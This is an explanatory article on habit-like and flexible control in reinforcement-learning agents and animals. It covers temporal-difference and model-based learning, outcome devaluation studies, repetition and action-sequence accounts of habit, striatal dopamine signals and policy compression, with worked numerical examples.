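# Habit-like policies and flexible control in reinforcement-learning agents

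## What makes an agent's behaviour habit-like or flexible?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game or a language model that carries out tasks, and psychologists use much the same mathematics to describe learning in rats and people. With experience, the agent acquires a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A stored policy is fast, but it may keep producing the same action after the reason for that action has disappeared. The agent can instead work out, at the moment of choice, what each action would lead to, given everything it has learned so far. This takes longer, but new information can change the result immediately.

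A policy is habit-like when it keeps making the same choice in a situation after the outcome's value or the environment changes, until the agent relearns that choice. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of a driver who turns onto the usual road at a junction despite knowing that construction work blocks it. Control is flexible when a choice changes as soon as relevant information arrives, without the agent having to retry the old choice first.

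*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the contrast between habit-like and flexible behaviour to a dispute that predates reinforcement learning, among psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century. Stimulus-response theorists held that practice strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman argued that rats in a maze learn a map of it. He pointed to rats that had wandered through a maze without finding any reward. When food later appeared there, they learned the way to it faster than rats new to the maze. Later experiments found evidence for both kinds of learning, often in the same animal.

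### States, rewards and values

In the formal setting the agent's situation is a state. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and moves to another state; the rules for which state follows which are the environment's transitions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and for that it needs some estimate of how good each state is. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a state as the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

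V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now.

An agent does not start out with these numbers. In model-free learning it estimates values, or a policy, directly from the rewards it experiences, without learning to predict what the environment will do. The standard method is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts one value after each step:

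V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, r the reward it received there, s′ the state it reached and η the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) and the old one. With η = 0.1, the stored value moves a tenth of the way towards the new estimate. The rule uses the stored value of the next state instead of waiting for all the rewards that follow, so the effect of a distant reward spreads backwards through the states, reaching each state's value only when the agent passes through that state. To choose between actions, agents commonly store a value for every pair of state and action and take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, works this way.

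Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises expected reward. Actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable, and the others less so. Murphy notes that these methods suit continuous actions, such as steering angles, but that their estimates of the right direction vary a great deal and learning can be slow. Many versions therefore also learn a value function as a baseline. In these actor-critic methods, the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. The trained policy can consist only of action probabilities, without any representation of the rewards that shaped them.

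In model-based control, by contrast, the agent chooses actions by computing their consequences with a model of the environment's transitions and rewards. The designer can supply the model, as with the rules of a board game, or the agent can learn it from data. The agent can search ahead when it chooses an action, which is called decision-time planning, or it can use the model earlier, in the background, to train a policy that it later follows without searching.

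### A reward that changes out of sight

Suppose an agent begins every round with a choice between two states, S1 and S2. S1 leads to S3 and then to S5, where the agent receives a reward of 10. S2 leads to S4 and then to S6, where it receives a reward of 4. No other state gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. After long training, the stored values have settled at 10 for S5, 9 for S3 and 8.1 for S1, and at 4 for S6, 3.6 for S4 and 3.24 for S2, so the agent picks S1.

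Now the reward at S5 falls to 1. For a while the experimenter starts every round at S3, so the agent moves from S3 to S5 and collects 1 without passing through S1. The stored value of S5 falls to 1 and that of S3 to 0.9. Then the experimenter offers the agent its original choice again.

A planner has changed one entry in its model, the reward at S5. It computes 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 for S1, compares this with 3.24 for S2, and goes to S2 on the first round.

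The temporal-difference learner still holds 8.1 for S1, because the rule changes a state's value only when the agent leaves that state, and the agent has not been there since the reward fell. It goes to S1. The update then gives

8.1 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 − 8.1) = 7.371

which is still far above 3.24. After n visits the value is 0.81 + 7.29 × 0.9ⁿ. Ten visits bring it to 3.35 and the eleventh to 3.10, so the agent needs 11 more visits to S1 before it prefers S2. Each of them costs 2.43 in discounted reward compared with the better choice.

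The agent cannot directly correct the 8.1, even though it has already learned the new reward from S5. As Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a stored value is a sum over everything that follows. The agent has kept only the total, so it cannot replace the part that came from S5. A policy-gradient agent has a similar problem: it has a high probability of choosing S1, and standard training lowers that probability only after the agent has chosen S1 again and done badly.

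The figure of 11 depends on these settings. It assumes that the value of S3 had fully settled before the choice returned, and with a learning rate of 0.5 it would fall to two.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

The example is modelled on outcome devaluation, a laboratory test that psychologists designed to find out whether an action is goal-directed. Experimenters reduce the value of an outcome while the animal is not performing the trained action, then check whether it performs the action less. Under Dolan and Dayan's criteria, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what it brings about and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses.

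The experimenter first trains rats to press a lever for food, some for a moderate period (say, four daily sessions) and others for an extensive one (say, fifteen). The experimenter needs both groups to test the hypothesis that the same action starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with practice.

The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat it and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride to make it ill. The lever is absent during this phase. If the rat pressed, ate and fell ill in one sequence, the illness would lower the learned value of pressing itself, and even an animal with no knowledge of outcomes would press less afterwards. Removing the lever serves the same purpose as starting the agent at S3.

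Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing. If pellets still arrived, the rat would taste one, find it disgusting and learn directly from that, so the test would measure new learning instead of what the animal already knew. Because unrewarded pressing fades in any case, the experimenter must compare it with pressing for food that has kept its value.

Rats press the lever much less for the devalued food after moderate training, but largely keep pressing after extensive training. In Christopher Adams's 1982 experiment, devaluation strongly reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards with the lever and had little effect in rats that had earned 500.

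Lesion studies suggest that the extensively trained rats had not simply failed to learn that the food was bad or forgotten what the lever delivered. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, made extensively trained rats sensitive to devaluation again. The long training had evidently not prevented these rats from learning about the outcome. Damage to the prelimbic cortex had the opposite effect, making even moderately trained rats press for food they no longer wanted.

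Habit formation depends on more than the amount of practice. Habits form more readily when there is a single action with a single outcome, and on schedules where a reward becomes available only after some interval, so that faster pressing brings little extra reward. Rats that choose between two levers that deliver different foods stay goal-directed for longer. Control can also differ between actions in the same sequence. Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats pressed the lever as before but pulled the chain much less. It is therefore safer to describe a particular choice under particular conditions as "habit-like" than a whole animal or agent.

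A related test, contingency degradation, keeps the food just as attractive but delivers it equally often whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less, because pressing no longer gets it more food.

### Does the test work in people?

A devaluation test identifies a habit when the action does not decline after its outcome loses value. Anything else that keeps a person responding will produce the same result, which has caused a good deal of trouble in human research.

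The best-known positive result comes from Tricomi and colleagues. Their participants pressed keys for two snack foods, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the foods until it lost its appeal. The one-day group then pressed less for that food but the three-day group did not, as in rats. However, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists three later studies that failed to reproduce the effect of longer training. Two of them, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found that most participants in both groups barely adjusted their pressing. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits within a single day, so training for three days adds nothing.

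Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that making people full does not reliably devalue snacks, since a full person may still want food to take home or may press out of boredom. So they used money instead. Of the 123 students who completed the experiment, they excluded 16 who had not learned which picture went with which reward. The remaining 107 pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars of equal value, 55 of them for one day and 52 for three. The students then learned from a message that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings. In the test that followed, rewards no longer appeared and the students responded at their own pace.

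People trained for one day and people trained for three both sharply reduced their pressing for the item that now cost them money, and the researchers detected no difference in this reduction between the two groups. A cluster analysis placed 71 people in a group that clearly adjusted and 36 in a group that adjusted less, though most of the 36 had still shifted in the right direction. The clear adjusters included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training and 31 of the 55 with one day, so extra practice was associated with less habit-like behaviour. People who rated the devalued item as more pleasant changed their pressing less. The rank correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much behaviour changed was 0.32, and the researchers found the same relation when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies (0.20 and 0.28).

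These correlations are modest. They account for only 4 to 10 per cent of the variation in ranks, so weak devaluation is unlikely to be the only reason people kept pressing, though crude pleasantness ratings would also lower the correlations. The team had not planned these analyses and ran no comparison group with the old food procedure, so the contrast with earlier studies may partly reflect the switch from food to money or from eating to written instructions. Still, the relation appears in three separate data sets, and it shows that goal-directed actions can look like habits when devaluation is weak. Experimenters need to check devaluation in each individual, because an average drop in pleasantness across a group cannot rule this out.

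The cluster method is also flawed because it put some participants who never pressed for the devalued item in the "insensitive" group. They had pressed so little during training that their scores could hardly change.

People do seem to have habits, which show more clearly when they have to respond quickly. Hardwick and colleagues taught participants four stimulus-response pairs, in one session or over four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. After longer practice, participants gave the old response by mistake more often, but only on trials that left little time to prepare. The same person, with the same training, can therefore look habit-like at a short deadline and flexible at a long one, which is a serious problem for self-paced tests such as the key-pressing task. In devaluation-style tests of artificial agents, the experimenter also has to know that the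 agent received information about the change, and how much computation it had available when it chose.

### Four kinds of change

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. Agents also face changes in where actions lead, which actions they can take, and what goal they are given. An agent that adapts to one kind of change may not adapt to another. The table applies each kind of change to the original S1 and S2 example and assumes that the agent learns of any change in the environment only from rounds that start at S3 or S4.

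| What changes | The change in the example | Planner with an updated model | Learner with stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | S5 pays 1 instead of 10 | S1 is worth 0.81 and S2 3.24; switches at once | Switches after 11 visits to S1 |
| Transitions | S3 now leads to S6, and S4 to S5 | S1 is worth 3.24 and S2 8.1; switches at once | Stays with S1 unless it explores |
| Available actions | The way from S3 to S5 closes, leaving a dead end that pays nothing | S1 is worth 0 and S2 3.24; switches at once | Switches after 9 visits to S1 |
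| Instructed goal | The agent must reach S6, whatever it pays | Chooses S2 at once | Stays with S1 unless the goal is an input to its policy |

In the second row, the stored value of S1 falls towards 3.24 after the swap but never below it. The stored value of S2 is still 3.24, although S2 is now worth 8.1. An agent that always chooses the option with the higher stored value will therefore never try S2 and update its value. The agent eventually corrects the value of an option that has become worse, because it keeps choosing that option. But it may never notice that a neglected option has improved, unless it sometimes explores by taking an action that looks worse.

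Experiments on people can separate the first two rows. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants learned two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw sequences that began with the second picture. In the reward condition, the two final rewards were swapped. In the transition condition, the third pictures were swapped along with their rewards. Finally, participants said which of the two opening pictures they preferred, without having seen either since the change. Someone who relied on a stored value for each opening picture would fail in both conditions, and a full planner would succeed in both. Someone who relied on the successor representation, a stored prediction of how often each future state will follow, would succeed in the reward condition but fail in the transition condition.

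When a route is closed at S3, an agent with a stored policy can look flexible there because it can skip that route and take the next best action. Its inflexibility shows at the first choice, where it still heads for S1.

An agent that is told its goal can be flexible without planning. Murphy describes goal-conditioned policies, which take both the state and the goal as inputs. With such a policy, an agent trained on many goals can head for S6 as soon as it is told to. This flexibility comes from the training and may not extend much beyond those goals, and the agent can still be habit-like when the transitions change.

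### Training method and behaviour

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, first divides reinforcement-learning algorithms into model-free and model-based methods, a classification based on how agents learn. Psychologists and neuroscientists often use the same terms for a difference in behaviour, with model-free control as the counterpart of habit and model-based control as the counterpart of goal-directed action. The two uses agree for the simplest algorithms. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* gives the usual view that model-free learners need to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change.

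The agreement breaks down easily. An agent might learn an accurate model of the six states, run thousands of simulated rounds through it, store the resulting values and from then on act on those values alone. Its training was model-based, but when the reward at S5 falls, it still values S1 at 8.1 and makes the same mistake as the temporal-difference learner until it reruns the simulation with the new reward. Even an agent that plans at every choice will keep computing 8.1 if its reward model is never updated. A model helps here only if it includes the new information and the agent then recomputes the values it uses to choose.

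Model-free training can also produce behaviour that looks planned. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, temporal-difference learning can produce choices that seem model-based when it uses a representation of future states instead of the current state alone. Goal-conditioned policies are another example, since model-free methods can train them.

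To test whether an agent is flexible, the experimenter has to change something, make sure the agent has received information about the change, and look at its first choice afterwards, before any new experience with the old action can correct its behaviour. The name of the training algorithm does not show how flexible the agent is.

### What habits are good for

Designers would often want an agent to have habits, because acting from a stored policy takes only one pass through a network or one comparison between a few numbers. A planner that looks ten steps ahead, with three actions available at each step, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences to consider, and even more outcomes if actions have uncertain results. It can cut the search short, but this makes it less accurate. Some decisions also leave no time for any search.

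Another weakness of planning, which Drummond and Niv stress, is that a model is never perfect and its errors add up with each simulated step. If each one-step prediction is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step prediction is entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. A well-practised stored value avoids this chain of predictions by averaging over what happened on many occasions, so it can be the better estimate for distant rewards in a familiar setting.

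Slow change can also be useful. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that habits serve an organism mainly in stable, low-risk settings, and that a habit that formed too quickly could take hold in an unstable setting and do harm. (They treat a habit as a rewarded response strengthened by repetition, whereas in the model of Zhang and colleagues repetition alone is enough.) Learning too quickly can also be harmful when rewards vary. Suppose S5 still pays 10 on average but the amount changes from round to round. Once learning has settled, the variance of the agent's stored value is η/(2 − η) times the variance of the reward. That is about 5 per cent at a learning rate of 0.1 and 33 per cent at 0.5, the rate that would have cut the agent's 11 wasted visits to two. Reward variation affects a planner even more if it overwrites its model with the latest reward. After a single low payment of 1 at S5,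 the planner would compute 0.81 for S1 and leave for S2, while the slow learner's value for S5 would fall only from 10 to 9.1 and it would correctly stay where it was.

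## Are habits stored values or repeated actions?

The temporal-difference learner in the earlier example kept choosing S1 because its stored value was out of date. In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that habits in animals and people work the same way, and many researchers now use "habitual" and "model-free" interchangeably. Two rival accounts explain the same persistence without a stored value. In one, a habit is a tendency to repeat an action that comes from having taken it many times, and in the other it is a chain of movements that runs to its end without checks. All three accounts can explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, so deciding between them requires other tests.

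### A value that reward has built up

On the stored-value account, midbrain dopamine neurons signal the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, and an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for devalued food for the same reason that the learner kept choosing S1.

The stored-value account is based on a learning rule supported by recordings of dopamine neurons, and it explains why habits usually form around actions that were once rewarded. It also implies that every habit is learned through reward.

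### A strength that grows with repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to an older view, in which a stimulus triggers an action directly and the animal does not evaluate the outcome at all. In their model, taking an action strengthens it. A simple form of the update is

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here H is the strength of an action in a given situation and α is the learning rate. The term a equals 1 if the agent has just taken that action and 0 if it took a different one. If the strength starts at zero, it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n repetitions in a row. With α = 0.05, it is 0.64 after 20 repetitions and 0.99 after 100. The equation doesn't include reward, so these figures are the same whether each choice led to a reward of 10 or 0.

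Devaluation leaves a habit based on repetition intact because it does not change how often the rat has pressed. In the S1 and S2 example, the stored-value learner stopped choosing S1 after 11 disappointing visits. An agent that acted on repetition alone would never stop, because each visit would strengthen its preference for S1.

A rule that copies whatever the agent does cannot learn which actions are worth taking. A value-based controller has to choose well first, and the habit then forms from its choices. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The value-based controller soon prefers B, but the habit keeps favouring A until the agent has been choosing B consistently. Under the simple update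 above, if the habit strength of A were 0.99, it would take 14 choices of B in a row for B to become the stronger action, and the value-based controller would have to make all of them.

Miller and colleagues therefore revise the usual classification. They count both model-free and model-based learning as value-based, and hence as forms of goal-directed control, and treat habits as value-free. They argue this partly from anatomy. Lesions can disrupt habits and goal-directed actions separately, but model-free and model-based computations occur in largely overlapping regions, most of them associated with goal-directed control.

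### A sequence that runs without checks

In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that practice links movements the animal first chose one at a time into a chunk, which it then selects as a single action. The chunk runs open-loop, meaning without feedback from the intermediate steps. In their account, a model-based planner still decides whether to start the chunk.

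One monkey learned to push three buttons in a fixed order as they lit up. When the experimenters moved the third light, the monkey still pushed the old third button on the first trial and sometimes on the second. In similar tasks, well-trained animals often respond before the next cue appears.

Dezfouli and Balleine give a rule for when chunking is worthwhile. Committing to the second action in advance costs the agent something whenever that action turns out not to be the best one, but it saves time. The agent should form the sequence if

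expected loss < R̄ × τ

where R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is the time saved. Suppose a first action leads equally often to two states. The same second action is best in one of them, but in the other it earns one drop of juice when two were available. The expected loss is half a drop. In their simulations, evaluating an action takes 400 milliseconds and continuing a sequence takes 100, so τ is 0.3 seconds. An agent that earns one drop a second gains only 0.3 drops from the saved time and should keep checking. At two drops a second it gains 0.6 and should chunk.

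Once a sequence forms, the agent stops computing prediction errors for the steps inside it, so its estimate of the loss no longer changes. The agent splits the sequence back into separate steps only when its overall rate of reward falls.

In one simulation of lever pressing, the sequence that forms is "enter the food tray, then press the lever". The food appears between the two actions, and entering the tray triggers the next press whatever the simulated rat finds there. After 3,000 choices no sequence had formed, and devaluing the food reduced pressing at once. After 9,000 choices the rat kept pressing after devaluation until the lack of reward broke up the sequence.

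The theory predicts a different result when the devalued outcome belongs to the whole sequence, because the planner considers that outcome before starting. Ostlund and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in one order for one food and in the reverse order for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats immediately performed the sequence for that food less often.

### Where the predictions differ

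| Test | Stored value | Repetition | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old action now delays reward | Action declines as disappointments lower its value | Action persists until a value-based controller has overridden it many times | Action persists until the overall rate of reward falls |
| The agent repeats an action that never pays | No habit forms | A habit forms | No sequence forms, since saved time is worth nothing |
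| The agent starts halfway through its routine | Habit persists if that state has its own stored value | Habit persists if the action is well practised in that state | Behaviour is flexible, because a sequence starts only from its first state |

Dezfouli and Balleine ran the first test on 32 rats that had earned either 120 or 360 deliveries of sucrose by pressing a lever. During the test, sucrose arrived every ten seconds without any pressing, but for half the rats each press postponed it by ten seconds. The other half, the controls, received sucrose at matching times whatever they did. Among rats that had earned 120 deliveries, those whose presses delayed the sucrose pressed less than the controls, but the two groups did not differ among rats that had earned 360.

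The stored-value account has trouble explaining why the overtrained rats kept pressing. Each press delayed the sucrose and each pause brought it, so prediction errors should have taught them to stop. A defender can reply that learning slows after long training in a stable setting. Dezfouli and Balleine object that slow learning cannot explain the devaluation result, since rats get no feedback about the new value in that test. This objection is not decisive, because stored values already explain that result and the account needs slow learning only for the delay test. But slow learning is an extra assumption, whereas repetition and chunking can each explain both results with one mechanism.

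The most direct evidence for the sequence account comes from a later study by Ostlund and colleagues, which Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) discuss in *Hierarchical Action Control*. The researchers distinguished lever presses that the rat followed with a trip to the food tray from lone presses. Devaluation reduced the press-and-approach pairs less than the lone presses. However, the food comes at the end of a press-and-approach pair, and according to the theory, devaluing the outcome at the end of a sequence should weaken the sequence. When rats repeatedly press and collect, the theory's prediction depends on where the sequence begins and ends, so testing it requires an independent way to locate those boundaries.

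The experiment in the second row of the table separates repetition from reward, which usually go together because people choose good options more often. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) did this by varying which shapes appeared together. Over five days, participants chose between shapes worth fixed numbers of points. Two shapes might both be worth 5 points, but one appeared mostly beside a shape worth 3 and the other mostly beside one worth 7. Someone maximising points would choose the first about 150 times and the second about 50. Participants saw the outcomes for both shapes after every choice, so that they also learned the value of the shape they rarely picked. In the final test, they saw the two equal shapes together for the first time and had 800 milliseconds to choose.

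Another task had no rewards. A frame marked which of two figures participants should select, and in one pair it marked the same figure 80 per cent of the time. Across the study, Nebe and colleagues found that choosing something more often in training produced a stronger habit at test, and they concluded that habits may arise without external reinforcement. The habit measure had little relation to measures based on value.

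The result favours the repetition account, but it concerns a preference between equally valuable options. A tendency that decides such choices may be far too weak to keep someone working for an outcome they no longer want. Nebe and colleagues also found no overlap between the different laboratory measures of habit and no association with the habits people reported in daily life, so it is unclear whether any of these tasks measures what people ordinarily mean by "habit".

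### What the two-step task separates

Much of the human evidence for equating habits with model-free learning comes from the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. On each trial, the participant chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to Y, while B usually leads to Y and otherwise to X. Each state gives a reward with a probability that drifts slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

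Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two learners, because after a common transition both make the same choice. Suppose a participant chooses A, unexpectedly lands in Y and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and chooses it again. A model-based learner learns that Y is rewarding and switches to B, which is more likely to lead there. If Y had given no reward, the model-free learner would tend to switch to B and the model-based learner would tend to stay with A.

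Researchers calculate two scores from each person's choices in the two-step task. The model-free score measures how much a reward makes the person repeat the last choice, whether the transition was common or rare. The model-based score measures how much that effect depends on the type of transition. Most people show both influences.

Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, tested whether these scores predict who will behave habitually in a devaluation test. In their first experiment, 90 people played two interleaved versions of the task online, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials they learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worthless. Each response cost one cent, and the results of choices were now hidden. People had ten opportunities to respond for each coin, and the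 researchers subtracted the number of responses for the worthless coin from the number for the valuable one. Most differences were close to 0 (no adjustment) or 10 (perfect adjustment).

People with higher model-based scores adjusted more. An increase of one standard deviation in the score went with an adjustment 1.26 responses larger (standard error 0.43). For the model-free score, the increase was 0.18 responses, with the same standard error, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 95 people, which used a single game in which the choice itself led to gold or silver, so the test examined associations participants had learned through experience. Differences in how well people understood the instructions, or in how eagerly they still collected the worthless coins, did not explain the pattern in either experiment.

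If a habit were a strong model-free value, strong model-free learners should have adjusted less, giving a negative coefficient. The first experiment's 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.66 to 1.02, which is consistent with a modest negative effect, but not with one as large as the positive effect of model-based learning. Gillan and colleagues warn against reading too much into the null result. Model-based and model-free learning might be two ends of one scale that the model-based score measures better, or model-free learning might produce habits only after much longer training.

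The study does support the link between model-based learning and goal-directed action. The people who failed to adjust may have had strong habits, or they may have planned badly.

The study does not support the repetition account either. If habits grow from repetition, we might expect people who tend to repeat their last choice regardless of reward to adjust less to devaluation. The first experiment showed no such relation, and in the second, people who repeated their choices more adjusted better. However, repeating a choice from one trial to the next may reflect steady attention more than habit, and habits have little chance to form when rewards keep drifting.

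Balleine and Dezfouli object to the usual reading of the two-step task. They used a version in which people made a second choice after arriving in X or Y. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when they had landed in the other state and the second choice no longer had the same meaning. These repetitions took less than about 380 milliseconds, compared with more than 437 when people departed from the sequence. Someone who repeats a rewarded sequence will repeat the first choice even after a rare transition, and so will score as model-free without having stored a model-free value for that choice. Sequence repetition cannot explain the scores in Gillan and colleagues' experiments, which had no second choice.

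### A dopamine signal for actions

The term (a − H) in the repetition rule is also a prediction error. It is large when an agent does something that its past behaviour did not predict, and it shrinks towards zero as the action becomes routine. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that behaves like this in the rear part, or tail, of the striatum in mice.

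The mice started each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which set off a burst of overlapping tones. Water was available at a port on one side if most of the tones were low, and on the other side if most were high. The researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly and reached a lower level of accuracy than 10 control mice. Removing only the dopamine neurons that project to this region had the same effect, without slowing the animals' movements. Temporarily silencing the region also made expert mice less accurate, so it matters for performance as well as for learning.

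Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It hardly responded to water, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly. To test whether this was simply a motor signal, the researchers checked whether it depended on how predictable the movement was. The signal declined over training, even after they allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the response it had last made to the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger signal again. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal.

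The researchers then used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice increasingly favoured the opposite side. They showed no such bias on individual stimulated trials, so the light was not pushing them to one side. The mice also did not seek out a place where they received the stimulation, and triggering the release when the outcome arrived did not change their choices, so the stimulation was not acting as a reward. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the moment of choice had no effect in this task. Mice were also more likely to repeat a choice after a naturally larger dopamine response in the tail, although this result came from only four mice.

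Greenstreet and colleagues built a model with two controllers to see how such a signal could help with learning. The controller that learned only from action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its initial random choices. The controller that learned from reward mastered it, and adding the other controller sped up learning, but only once the reward-driven controller had begun to choose consistently. As the model predicted, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on mice early in training, and the effect began to grow steadily once the animals were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

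This is strong evidence that a brain can strengthen an action because the animal took it, and that such learning takes over a task first learned through reward. It does not yet show that the result is a habit by the devaluation test. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that associations stored in this way should resist devaluation, but they leave to future work how much action prediction errors contribute to habits. The region may also carry other signals, since other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same mice.

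A dopamine signal that does not depend on reward is not necessarily a sign of habit. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral cue followed which. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum outside the tail tracked errors in predicting those cues, which had no value at the time. This learning builds a model of the environment, which the rats could later use to infer value. The signal in the tail differs because it predicts the animal's own action.

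### Building each kind of habit into an agent

A value table, or an equivalent network, is the only one of the three that can discover a good action without help. It can be corrected only while it receives a reward signal.

An action-frequency learner needs only a record of what the agent did in each situation. It does supervised learning on the agent's own past choices, so it can keep learning where rewards are rare or hard to measure. Because it copies mistakes as readily as good decisions, the designer has to pair it with a value-based controller that can override it. The designer should also keep the habit's learning rate, α, low enough that the habit does not form before the controller has settled on a good choice.

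A library of sequences can save the most computation, because the agent skips both observation and evaluation between steps. But this also means the agent can't react to changes during a sequence. A robot arm that has chunked "grasp, turn, release" will finish the turn and open its gripper over the bin even if the part slipped out at the start. Dezfouli and Balleine suggest letting the planner occasionally interrupt a running sequence, and keeping the single actions available alongside the chunks. Tests of such an agent should change a reward or a transition in the middle of a sequence as well as at its end. If only the end changes, the planner can respond, and the agent would look fully flexible.

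## Why would an agent keep a simple default policy?

Stored values, repetition and chunking explain how a habit could form, but they explain less about why a well-designed agent would have one, beyond the time it saves. Several research groups have studied this by penalising an agent for using information about the situation, then working out the best policy under that penalty. The resulting agent has a default policy, a simple policy that it follows unless the benefit of departing from it outweighs the penalty. For a person with half a second to press a key, the penalty represents effort and time. For an artificial agent, the usual reason for a default is that simple behaviour from old tasks can make new tasks quicker to learn.

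### Reward against information

Policy compression treats a policy as a channel that carries information from the state to the action. An agent that presses the same key whatever it sees uses no information. An agent that presses a different key for each of four equally common pictures uses two bits per choice. The general measure, called policy complexity, is the mutual information between states and actions:

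I(S;A) = Σ P(s) π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / P(a)]

The sum runs over all states and actions. P(s) is how often state s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that state, and P(a) is how often it takes a across all states. The logarithm is zero when the agent is as likely to take a in state s as it is on average.

The agent maximises b times its expected reward, minus I(S;A). The number b says how much reward counts against information, and a tighter limit on information means a lower b. Within one state, shifting a little probability from one action to another improves the total whenever b × Q(s,a) − log[π(a|s)/P(a)] is larger for the action that gains, where Q(s,a) is the value of action a in state s. At the best policy no such shift can help, so this quantity must be equal for all the actions the agent uses. With natural logarithms, that gives

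π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(b Q(s,a))

The agent starts from its usual habits of choice, P(a), and tilts them towards whatever is valuable here.

Suppose an agent takes action A 90 per cent of the time overall and action B 10 per cent, and B is worth 1 more than A in the current state. Action A then has a weight of 0.9, and action B has a weight of 0.1 × eᵇ.

| b | Chance of B with the 0.9/0.1 default | Chance of B with an even default |
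|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 86% | 98% |

B becomes the more likely choice once eᵇ exceeds 9, at b ≈ 2.2. Below that, the agent usually takes the worse action even though it has the correct value for B.

The table holds the default fixed, but in policy compression the default is the agent's own average behaviour, so it changes as that behaviour changes. Suppose B is better by 1 in a tenth of situations and A is better by 1 in the rest. At b = 1, an agent with the 0.9/0.1 default takes B 23 per cent of the time where B is better and 4 per cent of the time elsewhere, or about 6 per cent overall. If that becomes its new default, it takes B even less often, and with repeated updates the share of B shrinks towards zero. At b = 4, the same process settles with B at 8.5 per cent overall and at 84 per cent where it is better. For any b below 2.2, the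 best compressed policy is always to take A, so an agent with little capacity to spare can do best by ignoring its situation and being wrong a tenth of the time.

### Do people compress their policies?

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) studied this question with three tasks that 200 people completed online. In each task, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures, usually with two seconds to respond. The researchers made one key more useful overall and measured how often people pressed it for pictures where it had no advantage.

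In one task, one picture appeared on 60 per cent of trials and two others on 20 per cent each. When people pressed a wrong key for a rare picture, they favoured the key that was correct for the common picture, although both wrong keys were rewarded equally often. The effect was small (0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare pictures). In another task, one key was always rewarded for every picture, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was always rewarded. An agent that learned about each picture separately would use both keys equally for those two pictures, but people preferred the shared key by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. They also used less information and earned more reward than in a condition where each picture had its own single correct key.

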